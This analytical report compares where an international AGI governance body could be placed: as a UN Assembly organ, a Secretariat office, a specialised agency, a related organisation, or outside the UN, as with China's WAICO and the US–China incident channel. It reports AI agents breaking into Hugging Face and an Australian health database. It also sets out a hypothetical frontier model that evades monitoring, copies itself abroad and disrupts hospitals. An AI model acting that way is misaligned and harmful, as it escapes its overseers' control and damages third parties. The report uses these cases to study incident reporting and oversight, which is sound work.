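The campaign began with more modest demands. In 2000, environment ministers asked for a review of what a "greatly strengthened institutional structure" would require, according to Stakeholder Forum's *UNEP Building a New Governance Model for Environmental Sustainability* (2013). At the 2002 Johannesburg summit on sustainable development, governments could not even agree to open the Governing Council to all states, and referred the question to the Assembly.

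France hosted a conference in Paris in February 2007 at which 46 states called for UNEP to become a "fully fledged" member of the UN system, according to a briefing by Kostakos. That was less than a quarter of the UN's members. In consultations at the Assembly during the same session, governments agreed fairly easily that environmental work needed more money and better science. They disagreed mainly over whether to create a new institution, with one group wanting to build on what already existed, according to a UN summary of the talks.

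Diplomats tried to get around the disagreement by discussing UNEP's functions before its legal form. The German research institute SWP (2011) counts three successive rounds of talks from 2006 and credits this approach with building trust. But delegations were still divided over agency status at a Governing Council meeting in Nairobi in February 2012, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

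The most important opponent was the United States, which was also a major donor. UNEP's funding was voluntary, so if the United States refused to join a new agency, it might also stop donating. *Environment agency becomes crunch issue in Rio talks* (Ingham, 2012) quoted a warning that this would be "a major blow". As a compromise, Lucien Chabason of the French institute IDDRI suggested that the coming UN conference in Rio de Janeiro could strengthen UNEP at once and also open negotiations on an agency.

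Governments adopted only the first half. In June 2012 they reaffirmed the 1972 resolution and invited the Assembly to open the Governing Council to every UN member. They also asked for "secure, stable, adequate and increased" money from the regular budget, according to the text that UNEP reproduces. IISD (2012) reported that the Assembly agreed on 21 December 2012 and appealed to donors to give more. The enlarged Council met two months later. UNEP's head, Achim Steiner, called the decision "a watershed moment" in a UNEP statement. The Assembly soon renamed the Council but specified that this did not change the Council's function or UNEP's mandate, according to IISD.

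| | UNIDO | UNEP |
|---|---|---|
| The Assembly creates it | November 1966 | December 1972 |
| Governments call for a higher status | March 1975 | February 2007 |
| Governments agree on a change | April 1979 | June 2012 |
| The change takes effect | June 1985 | February 2013 |
| Result | An agency with its own members and compulsory dues, which states can leave | An Assembly organ with every UN member on its governing body, still reliant on gifts |

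UNEP's supporters got less than UNIDO's did, but governments took only eight months to carry out what they had agreed in Rio, because no parliament had to ratify it.

### The argument over a world environment organisation

Scholars disagreed about whether agency status would have made much difference to UNEP. The political scientist Frank Biermann, one of the most persistent advocates of the change, argued in *Reforming Global Environmental Governance* that the UN had long given each major field its own agency and that the same status would strengthen UNEP's authority. He argued that it would also let governments negotiate environmental treaties in committees of the agency's own assembly.

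Biermann was responding to the hundreds of environmental agreements that governments had signed, many with separate secretariats and meetings. *The Emerging Debate on the Need for a World Environment Organization* therefore proposed that states first upgrade UNEP and leave the existing treaties alone, then integrate the treaties more closely in the long run. A later study, *Environmental policy integration and the architecture of global environmental governance*, also favoured an upgrade in the longer term, provided that states streamlined other institutions too. *A World Environment Organization* (Biermann and Bauer, 2006) brought supporters and critics together and listed France and Germany among the governments in favour.

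Adil Najam, a scholar of international relations, made the best-known case against a new environmental organisation in the journal *Global Governance* in 2003. He thought reformers had mistaken a lack of political will for a structural problem, and that a new organisation would not make reluctant governments act. He also saw faults in the existing system. *Global Environmental Governance*, which he wrote with Papa and Taiyab, describes it as having outgrown its original design, with redundancies and high maintenance needs. Juma (2000), in *The Perils of Centralizing Global Environmental Governance*, was more worried about cost. He expected a new organisation to add a layer of bureaucracy because the existing bodies would remain.

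Maria Ivanova questioned the premise of the debate in *Institutional design and UNEP reform* (2012), finding that UNEP's shortcomings had little inherent connection to its legal form. Its designers had deliberately made it a small, agile body that would prompt others to act, and she thought their reasoning was still valid. Hanschel's *UNEP plus X* (2013) quotes her as saying that agency status "is not a panacea". In *UNEP in Global Environmental Governance* (2010), she had looked for explanations in UNEP's design, its leadership and its location in Nairobi, far from most other UN offices.

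UNIDO's history mostly supports Ivanova. It obtained the status and compulsory dues that UNEP's supporters wanted, but within 12 years it had lost its largest contributor and a fifth of its budget. UNEP, without being an agency, brought governments together to negotiate the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. These cases make it hard to argue that agency status by itself brings money or results, though two organisations in different fields cannot prove a rule, and UNIDO might have done even worse under the Assembly.

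### Where AGI differs from the environment

Much of Biermann's case depends on the large number of environmental treaties. There are no treaties on AGI, so an AGI agency would have nothing to consolidate, but it also would not have to win over dozens of secretariats with their own members and budgets, which is one of the obstacles to reform that UNEP faced. A weaker version of his argument applies if states expect to make several agreements on AGI, such as one on incident reports and another on computing power, because it will be easier to place them under one body at the start than to merge them 30 years later.

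Juma's objection also applies to AI, because the UN already has more than 700 AI projects and a new agency could become one more organisation asking the others to coordinate. Najam's applies too, because the United States rejects global control of AI, and converting the Scientific Panel into an agency would not change its position.

Ivanova's argument applies to an observatory or a scientific review, which depends mainly on good people, a capable leader and a sensible location. An Assembly organ can have all of these. Choosing a location for an AGI body would be awkward, though, because most of the specialists work in the United States and China, and either country would distrust a headquarters in the other. The argument does not apply to compulsory inspection, where legal form matters much more because it needs a treaty. UNEP's tasks were mostly to study, advise and encourage, so the question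 of legal form hardly arose. The founders of an AGI body should first ask whether they will want inspectors.

### What an upgrade would take

UNIDO became an agency because developing countries had the votes to demand it and the large contributors eventually agreed to join. UNEP's supporters had neither a clear majority nor the consent of a major donor. An AGI body would probably start in UNEP's position. A large majority appointed the Scientific Panel over American objections, but those countries would not necessarily vote for an agency. The United States has less financial leverage here than it had at UNEP, because it is not among the Panel's known donors, and its main leverage is access to the laboratories.

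Timing is a bigger problem. Ten years passed between the Lima conference and UNIDO's opening as an agency, and the delay did little harm because industrial development was going to take decades anyway. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two years after the Advisory Body had judged an agency premature. If states intend to upgrade an AGI body, they should not wait for it to prove itself before starting on a treaty. They could put a date for negotiations in the founding resolution and have the body's staff prepare drafts in the meantime.

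The 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact could strengthen the Scientific Panel much as the General Assembly strengthened UNEP in 2012, but governments might then treat that change as a substitute for a treaty. The campaign for an environment agency lost much of its purpose after the 2012 decision.

UNEP's work on the ozone layer suggests another way to combine the two forms. An Assembly organ could study AGI and convene treaty negotiations, and the resulting treaty could set up a separate inspectorate with its own members. The organ would not have to become an agency. If a state left the treaty, as 12 countries left UNIDO, it would still be a member of a UN body where it could be questioned. The drawback would be some of the fragmentation that Biermann wanted to end, with two budgets and two sets of meetings.

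Whichever route they take, negotiators could borrow UNIDO's rule that 80 ratifying states must agree before the constitution takes effect. The rule gave the large contributors time to join without naming any of them, so no single government had a formal veto. An AGI treaty could use it to wait for the leading AI states, with a deadline after which the others could go ahead. The exit clause needs to be stricter than UNIDO's. It could require several years' notice and let inspectors keep their access to any system that a company had trained while its country was a member. The United States and China might refuse to sign on those terms. The founders would then have to decide whether to let them join with a right to leave within a year or to do without them.

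## WAICO and the US–China channel, set up outside the UN

A government that dislikes a UN body can leave it, as 12 countries left UNIDO, or build an alternative. In 2026 both leading AI states built alternatives. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) by treaty in July, and in September it agreed with the United States to set up a channel for serious AI incidents. WAICO has a headquarters and 38 signatories, but China is the only signatory that leads in frontier AI. Only a few sentences of the agreement with the United States have been published, though the two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's largest known AI clusters.

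### A treaty in twelve months

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country formally announced it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement there. Another eight signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, gives the full list of signatories for August in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

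| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Russia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, China, Pakistan, Oman, Myanmar, Laos, Cambodia, Malaysia, Indonesia | Iran, Viet Nam, Brunei |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
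| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia are not on the list, and neither is any member of the European Union. India did not sign either, although most other members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, did. Many governments that did not join still attended the conference that opened the day after the signing. It drew official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

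The international lawyer Magliveras (2026), who has analysed the WAICO agreement article by article, expects the EU not to join because it already has its own AI law. The United States has no comparable federal law, so its absence is more likely due to distrust of an organisation that China proposed and hosts.

WAICO's purposes are to make AI available to all, widen international cooperation, narrow the gap in access to AI and address its risks together. It will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help train people, encourage open-source development and bring national strategies, rules and technical standards closer together. Article 3 limits it to civilian AI, as the preamble of resolution 79/325 limits the Scientific Panel. Magliveras describes no inspectors, licences or right to test models. WAICO therefore covers two of the tasks an AGI body might have, convening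 states and some work on standards.

The agreement creates two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise a decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and two thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could then carry a decision.

Magliveras worries about WAICO's first months, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members, he writes, two could hold a meeting and one could decide alone. One vote out of two is less than two thirds, so one member could decide alone only if the other abstained. But he is right that the threshold is very low, since the IAEA's statute needed 18 ratifications. A few early members of WAICO could settle its rules of procedure, financial regulations and scale of dues before most signatories had a vote.

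China's legislature approved the agreement in November, the first of the 38 signatories to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government followed on or shortly before 18 November, as Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. China and Russia need only one more country to ratify.

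Members will pay yearly dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency with ten classes of contribution and an extra one for the least developed members. WAICO may also earn money from projects and accept gifts from other governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. So a Chinese AI company could help fund the organisation that introduces it to foreign customers. Members can leave on a year's notice.

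### Guterres in Shanghai

The agreement makes WAICO an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its functions include promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI and cooperating with other international organisations. When China proposed WAICO, its officials called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and the new organisation a "useful supplement", as Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported.

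Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he told the conference the next day that WAICO was a "natural development" of the AI governance initiative President Xi Jinping launched in 2023. He also said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that every nation needs a seat at the table. That argument supports a universal body better than one that most states have not joined. His presence gave WAICO some prestige but no legal tie to the UN, because only member states can approve one.

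### How WAICO could join the UN system

To become a specialised agency, WAICO would need an agreement with the Economic and Social Council and the General Assembly's approval. It would also need "wide international responsibilities". AI is easily a broad enough subject, but having only 38 members makes WAICO's case less convincing, although the Charter sets no minimum. Like the IAEA, WAICO could instead become a related organisation, which would require only the Assembly's approval.

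The Security Council has no part in either procedure, so the United States could not use its veto. If every UN member voted, WAICO would need 97 votes in the Assembly, 59 more than its 38 signatories. China could seek the additional votes from the developing countries that supported the Scientific Panel. To become a specialised agency, WAICO would also need 28 of the 54 votes in the Economic and Social Council.

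The International Organization for Migration is an encouraging precedent for China. The United States and its allies founded its predecessor in 1951, outside the UN and without the Soviet bloc. It became a related organisation of the UN only in 2016, by which time it had members from every region. WAICO may also have to wait for that status until its membership looks less like one side of a rivalry.

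WAICO's own members could block the change more easily than the United States could. If all 38 attended the Council and voted, 13 could defeat it. China could probably stop it alone, because it proposed WAICO and hosts it. China might well prefer to keep WAICO independent than to accept UN reporting duties and the Assembly's comments on the budget.

WAICO could take the smaller step of seeking observer status in the General Assembly, which would let it attend and speak but not vote. The Assembly usually grants this status by consensus, and objections from a few governments have delayed other organisations' requests for years. The United States would therefore have a better chance of obstructing a request for observer status than of defeating an agreement that a majority supported.

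A link to the UN would make a separate UN agency for AGI harder to justify, even though it would give WAICO neither inspectors nor jurisdiction over American companies. China could argue that members should amend WAICO's treaty instead of founding another organisation. Sponsors of an AGI agency therefore have reason to watch any application for such a link closely.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

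Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026. According to the American account quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November, and had agreed to create a bilateral channel "for SI incidents".

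SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general. He dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. The dialogue is therefore not limited to AGI, or to superintelligence in the sense the Advisory Body used when discussing thresholds. The American proposal to rename AI in the ITU's resolution probably had the same origin. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government's statement, which refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and to "AI incidents". Apart from the name, the two texts are almost identical.

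Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for the channel in preparatory meetings with Chinese officials. On 10 November he said the two sides expected to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping AI subject to human judgement, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to discuss the dialogue further in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies on 18 and 19 November.

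The published terms of the US–China channel leave out most of what an official on duty would need to know. They give no starting date, definition of an incident or list of what each side must disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out in September. On the eve of the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

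What the two countries report to each other would depend on how they define an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country might trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The United States might have had to tell China about the break-in at Hugging Face under Triolo's definition, but probably not under Chan's.

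Triolo also said that each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise an official might learn of an incident from the news and have nothing to add when the other side called. Another Brookings scholar, Melanie Sisson, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI. The channel seems much more useful for accidents, because a government that had ordered an attack would have little reason to announce it. The channel could still help a government convince its rival that an apparent attack was an accident.

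A more basic limit is that the channel connects only two states. On 23 September, just before the two leaders met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The channel's published terms would not require either party to warn Australia about such an incident.

Nuclear diplomacy offers a model for filling this gap. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for crises between themselves. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments negotiated a convention that requires a country to notify any other country its nuclear accident may affect, either directly or through the IAEA. A UN body could pass on AI alerts in the same way without inspecting anyone, though the United States and China would have to agree to share them.

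Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the summit may have achieved about as much as the relationship allows. He also thinks China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to make concessions. Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi was more cautious, saying that AI must always remain under human control.

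### Global governance, and what the United States will accept

The Security Council discussed frontier AI on 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met at the White House. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the ministerial briefing. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses in cyber security, biology and chemistry. That would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

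The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Trump had told the Assembly the day before that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to a Xinhua report in China Daily. Yet by the end of the week he had agreed to exchange warnings with China. The United States appears to object to supervision by a large group of states, which leaves room for a limited bargain with a rival.

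American withdrawals from other bodies suggest the same, though the United States has not left them all. It left the World Health Organization in January 2026 and will leave UNESCO at the end of the year, but it has kept its seat on ICAO's Council and won one on the ITU's. Both agencies do technical work that American companies depend on. The United States would be more likely to join an AGI body with a narrow task and an assured American seat than one with a broad mandate, though the present administration might refuse to join either.

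Voting rules could also affect whether the United States and China join. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* contrasts the International Seabed Authority, which lacks weighted voting and failed to bring in the United States, with the fusion project ITER. The United States, China, Russia, India and the EU all belong to ITER, where votes are weighted and many decisions must be unanimous. The comparison is imperfect because the United States also objected to the rules on sharing seabed wealth and technology, and ITER does not inspect its members. But ITER shows that the United States and China can belong to the same technical organisation outside the UN.

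### France, China and the rest

The Security Council appeals to France because it can bind all UN members, but the United States and China each have a veto there. A briefing can educate ministers and establish that AGI belongs on the agenda, but it creates no obligations. At the Assembly, President Emmanuel Macron put more weight on national and regional strength. He wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, and to be able to audit the systems it uses, instead of relying on "a handful of private actors". France also intends to compete in frontier AI, so it would be subject to any stricter rules it sponsored.

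China supports the UN's role, runs its own organisation, WAICO, and deals directly with the United States. These positions are compatible, and China gives up little by holding them. None yet requires it to admit an outside inspector. In the UN it can speak with the developing countries, in WAICO it has the advantages of the host, and in the bilateral channel it deals with its main rival as an equal.

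The European Union supported the UN's two new AI bodies, but it has also been building binding AI rules outside the UN. In May 2026 it ratified the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Non-European countries, including Canada, Israel and Japan, have signed the treaty too. It would therefore be inconsistent for Europeans to object to WAICO merely because it is outside the UN.

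For the Group of 77, access to AI and training matters at least as much as safety. Some of its members do not see WAICO as a substitute for the UN. Brazil is a founding member of WAICO, but its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained at the Assembly that technology companies were bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. He said failing to regulate them would be "an unforgivable historical omission". South Africa signed the WAICO agreement and also endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models.

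Smaller countries are also keeping their options open. Viet Nam asked the UN for help with AI skills in January and signed up to WAICO in July. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's convention. Dominica, which has fewer than 100,000 people but the same vote as the United States in the General Assembly, is also a WAICO signatory. But each extra organisation brings dues, meetings and documents, and a very small foreign ministry cannot follow them all. A single UN body would be less of a burden for such a country, provided it offered as much practical help as WAICO promises.

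### Rivals, or a division of work?

At present the bodies overlap less than their names suggest.

| Task | UN bodies | WAICO | US–China arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | The Scientific Panel's reports | No equivalent panel so far | Private exchange of views on risks |
| Convening states | The Global Dialogue, for all members | A Council of its own members | Talks between two governments |
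| Setting standards | Voluntary work in the ITU and UNESCO | Bringing members' standards closer together | Comparing ways of testing models |
| Warning of incidents | No channel between states | No channel described in the agreement | A channel agreed, with few details |
| Certifying and inspecting | None | None | None |

The case that WAICO weakens the UN depends mostly on access to technology. WAICO promises developing countries training and technology without asking them to accept inspections or limits on dangerous systems. If it keeps that promise, a similar offer from the sponsors of a UN body will be worth less to those countries.

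Standards could have a similar effect. SESEC points out that most WAICO members have limited technical capabilities, and asks whether they will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. Thirty-eight governments that had already adopted the same standards would be an influential group in the ITU or in negotiations on an AGI treaty. They might speed up an agreement if the standards were good and acceptable to other countries, but they might also make compromise harder, since each government would have systems and contracts to protect.

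There is little evidence so far that WAICO has prompted the UN to do more. The Security Council briefing and the 22 leaders' call came about two months after the signing, but both also followed the OpenAI break-in, which is a much likelier cause. Magliveras expects WAICO to gain importance because the UN's current AI work cannot produce binding law. WAICO has not produced any binding law either, and its members would need to agree on some before other governments felt pressure to respond.

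The US–China channel has more potential to help a UN body. To make it work, both governments would have to decide which incidents count, require their companies to report them and appoint technical staff who can judge the reports. An international AGI body would need the same things from its two most important members. But if the United States and China felt safe enough with a private channel, they might see even less reason to accept outside scrutiny.

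The non-proliferation treaty is the best precedent for a private understanding that became a wider agreement. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva, after settling many of their differences between themselves. The drafts left the article on inspections blank, and the two countries did not agree on it until January 1968. The General Assembly endorsed the finished treaty that June. The treaty gave the job of inspection to the IAEA, which already existed, and exempted both superpowers from compulsory inspection.

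## How the placements compare on legitimacy, speed, expertise, budget and power

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty drew on several kinds of institution, but most of the bodies in the cases have a single placement and are easier to compare.

| Test | Organ of the Assembly | Office in the Secretariat | Specialised agency | Related organisation | Outside the UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | 117 states approved the Scientific Panel's members; the United States voted against | UN members asked for ODET in the Global Digital Compact | ICAO has 193 members, but the United States is leaving UNESCO | The IAEA's statute could not take effect without three of five named powers | WAICO has 38 signatories and the US–China channel two parties |
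| Speed | The Panel took 17 months to set up and about two months to assess the July break-in | ODET opened in 101 days, taking over an existing office | ICAO's convention took 28 months to take effect; a new standard takes about two years | The IAEA opened less than four years after Eisenhower's speech; wider inspection powers came in 1997 | WAICO went from proposal to signature in a year |
| Expertise | The Panel has 40 experts but no right to company data | None of the 16 posts requested for ODET was for testing models | Companies lend engineers to the ITU | The IAEA employs about 2,500 people | Neither government has said who will staff the US–China channel |
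| Budget | The Panel relies on gifts and borrowed staff | ODET got $1.62 million for 2025, 60 per cent of the request | ICAO has about $90 million a year; UNIDO lost a member that paid a quarter of its dues | The IAEA has more than €400 million a year | WAICO may accept gifts from companies |
| Power over states | No state has to act on the Panel's findings | ODET can ask other UN bodies to cooperate but cannot instruct them | ICAO's members must apply a standard or declare how their rules differ | 182 states have accepted full nuclear inspection; five nuclear powers need not | WAICO has no inspectors |

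These bodies deal with different subjects, so placement does not explain every difference between them. The IAEA has far more money than ODET mainly because governments fear nuclear weapons. A related organisation for AGI would not automatically get as much.

### Founding a body and getting it to act

A treaty body need not take much longer to set up than an Assembly organ. Counting from the first commitment or proposal, the Assembly's Scientific Panel took 17 months, while two treaty bodies, ICAO and the IAEA, took 29 and 43 months. But the United States wanted both treaties, and UNIDO's conversion from an Assembly organ to a specialised agency took ten years.

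The number of parties also affects speed. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38 per cent cut. The later round also covered more subjects, so the number of parties does not fully explain the delay.

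Once a body exists, its speed depends mostly on who may decide without consulting everyone else. ICAO's Council and the Scientific Panel can act without a vote of all members, while the Global Dialogue has to wait for its yearly meeting. The United Nations AI Advisory Body had proposed two meetings a year, where governments could also voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents, and quarterly research digests from the panel. States agreed to only one meeting a year and let the panel decide whether to publish anything extra. Details like these can easily slow a body down, but founders can get them right in the original resolution with little effort.

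Acting quickly usually means trusting a few people, so speed conflicts with wide participation. ICAO eases the conflict by letting a majority of all members overturn what its Council adopts. An AGI body could do the same for urgent safety standards, but have them take effect after days instead of months.

### Wide membership and the consent of the leading AI states

A body can represent nearly every country and still lack the consent of the government whose companies matter most to its work. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored 15 AI institutions and agreements in June 2026, before WAICO had a treaty. Their scoring shows how hard it is to get both broad representation and that government's consent. They rated membership from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to all states. They rated priorities by adding the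 emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting the emphasis on rights and safety. On priorities, the EU's AI Act scored −2, WAICO +2, and the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue together 0.

Guey and colleagues wanted to show that WAICO is almost unique in combining open membership with a focus on development. By their scores, none of the 15 is both open to every state and inclined towards rights and safety. The closest is the 2023 Bletchley summit, which scored 0.6 for membership and −1 for priorities. A universal body concerned mainly with the dangers of AGI would therefore be new to AI governance. The scores depend on the researchers' reading of founding texts, and perhaps nobody has seriously tried to create such a body. But a universal body will tend to give development a large place, as the Global Dialogue has.

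Founders could try to win over a reluctant power by asking less of everyone. Cihon and colleagues recount that climate negotiators put few legal obligations in the 2015 Paris Agreement so that the American president could join without Senate approval. The United States later left anyway. An AGI treaty weakened in the same way might end up with neither strong rules nor the United States. Yet American absence would hurt a strict AGI treaty more than a climate agreement, because other countries can still cut their own emissions but cannot inspect American laboratories.

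Companies' cooperation matters as well. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that private firms make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, how fast and with which safeguards. He notes that in the Global Digital Compact states committed to bringing their digital laws into line with international law, but only called on companies to respect human rights. Natorski puts more weight on governments, which he thinks still set the agenda and decide what multilateral agreements contain. Both can be right, because companies decide what happens where governments have made no rules. A UN body would mostly have to reach companies through their governments, and its placement determines what it can require of those governments.

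### Who gains votes and who pays

When each state has one vote, small countries gain the most and large contributors the least. The United States has been paying 22 per cent of UNESCO's compulsory dues while holding about half a per cent of the votes. An AGI body under the Assembly would have the same imbalance.

A board with reserved seats gives the leading states more protection, though how much depends on the majority required. The ten leading aviation states on ICAO's Council cannot stop a standard if the other 26 members support it, because adoption takes only 24 votes. The 13 advanced nuclear states on the IAEA's Board would lose an ordinary vote 22 to 13 if all the other members opposed them, but together they could block the budget, which the Board sets by a two-thirds majority.

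If votes were weighted by computing power, the United States could pass a two-thirds vote alone, so China would have no reason to join. The founders could instead require two majorities, one among the leading AI states and one among all members. If the first group consisted only of the United States and China, each would have a veto. In a group of seven or eight, neither would have one, but those two governments might then decline to join.

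An appointed official can act without waiting for a vote. ODET's head can call a government without anyone's approval, and small states can ask him for help as easily as large ones can. But states don't vote on his advice. They influence him mainly through the budget and the choice of Secretary-General, where the Security Council's permanent members have the most say. The IAEA combines the two systems. An appointed director general runs inspections, and a board of governments judges the results.

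At the ITU, companies and other non-voting members will provide about a ninth of all dues under the draft financial plan. AI developers could similarly pay for inspections. The treaty should then fix the fees in advance, so that no company could threaten to stop paying over a bad result.

### A model escapes, and three countries are affected

Suppose countries A, B and C all belong to the UN, and a company in A is testing a frontier model. The model evades the company's monitoring and copies itself to rented computers in B. From there it breaks into a hospital network in C, and the hospitals lose access to their patients' records.

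Whether anyone outside the company hears of the escape depends first on country A's law. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier models, mostly require a report only once harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft or escape of a model's weights, the files that make up the trained model, counts only if it causes death, injury or property damage. The only exception the paper found is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The model in this example might qualify, but one that escaped through a security gap without deceiving its developer might not.

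They propose that any loss of developer control be reported directly to international authorities, even without confirmed harm, just as the World Health Organization's members must report every case of smallpox. But when they tried their criteria on ten documented incidents, the one involving loss of control produced only an alert, the middle of three grades.

What outsiders can do next depends on the placement.

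| Placement and model | Who may ask for information | Who must answer | Who decides what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly organ, like the Scientific Panel | Its experts | Nobody | The Assembly, which can only recommend |
| Secretariat office, like ODET | Its head or the Secretary-General | Nobody | Each government, or the Security Council if the Secretary-General turns to it |
| Specialised agency, like ICAO | Investigators from the countries involved | Member governments, as the treaty provides | The agency's council on standards; each government on access to its market |
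| Related organisation, like the IAEA | The agency's inspectors | Governments that have accepted inspection | The agency's board on violations; the Security Council on sanctions |
| Outside the UN, like the US–China channel | The other government | Nobody, on the published terms | The two governments |

On the first day, no international body can stop the copies. The cloud company in B can switch off its computers, the developer in A has the logs, and the hospitals in C can disconnect their network. They mainly need to find out about one another. The Scientific Panel has no procedure for this. A Secretariat office with somebody on duty could call all three governments within hours if A had told it. Under a treaty like the one on nuclear accidents, A would have to warn B and C. If only A and B had a channel, C might first learn of the problem from its hospitals.

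A duty to notify therefore matters more on the first day than where the body sits, and it may be easier to agree on than inspection. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes China, the European Union and the United States as moving independently towards rapid incident reporting and responses graded by severity.

In the first month, the question is who can see the evidence. The Scientific Panel could start a brief but would depend on what the company published. A Secretariat office could arrange help for C's hospitals and collect each government's account. The Secretary-General could also take the matter to the Security Council, where A could block any binding measure if it were a permanent member.

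Aviation has a more useful procedure. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft may take part. The aim is to prevent another accident rather than to assign blame. A preliminary report is due within 30 days. An AGI treaty would first have to settle how to decide where such an incident happened. If the incident were held to have happened in C, investigators there would still need A's help to get the developer's logs.

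Inspectors with powers like the IAEA's could visit both the developer in A and the data centre in B, compare records and look for further copies of the model, but only if A and B had accepted inspection. If A had the same exemption as the nuclear powers, inspectors could examine the data centre the model had escaped to but not the developer's laboratory.

In the first year, the Assembly could recommend that A license its developers, and A could ignore it. The Secretary-General could ask for more staff and might get a decision in the next budget. An agency that worked at ICAO's usual pace would still be drafting a new containment standard, although other governments could meanwhile keep A's developer out of their markets. An inspectorate's board could find that A had broken the treaty and report it to the Security Council, where a veto might block any action. C would probably also want compensation.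 The Advisory Body listed coordinating remedies for harm among the possible tasks of a future AI agency, but no existing UN body does this for AI.

Country C has the most at stake and, under most of these placements, the least access to evidence. It can take part in the debate if the body has wide membership, but it has a right to answers from A only under a treaty that binds A.

### One central body or several?

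Cihon and colleagues examined the general version of this problem in 2020, defining centralisation as how far a single institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a subject. They found that centralisation brings political power and efficiency, but that central institutions can be slow and brittle, and that it is hard to combine strict rules with many members. They also found that its effects on governments' freedom to choose the forum that suits them, and on coordination between policies, could be good or bad.

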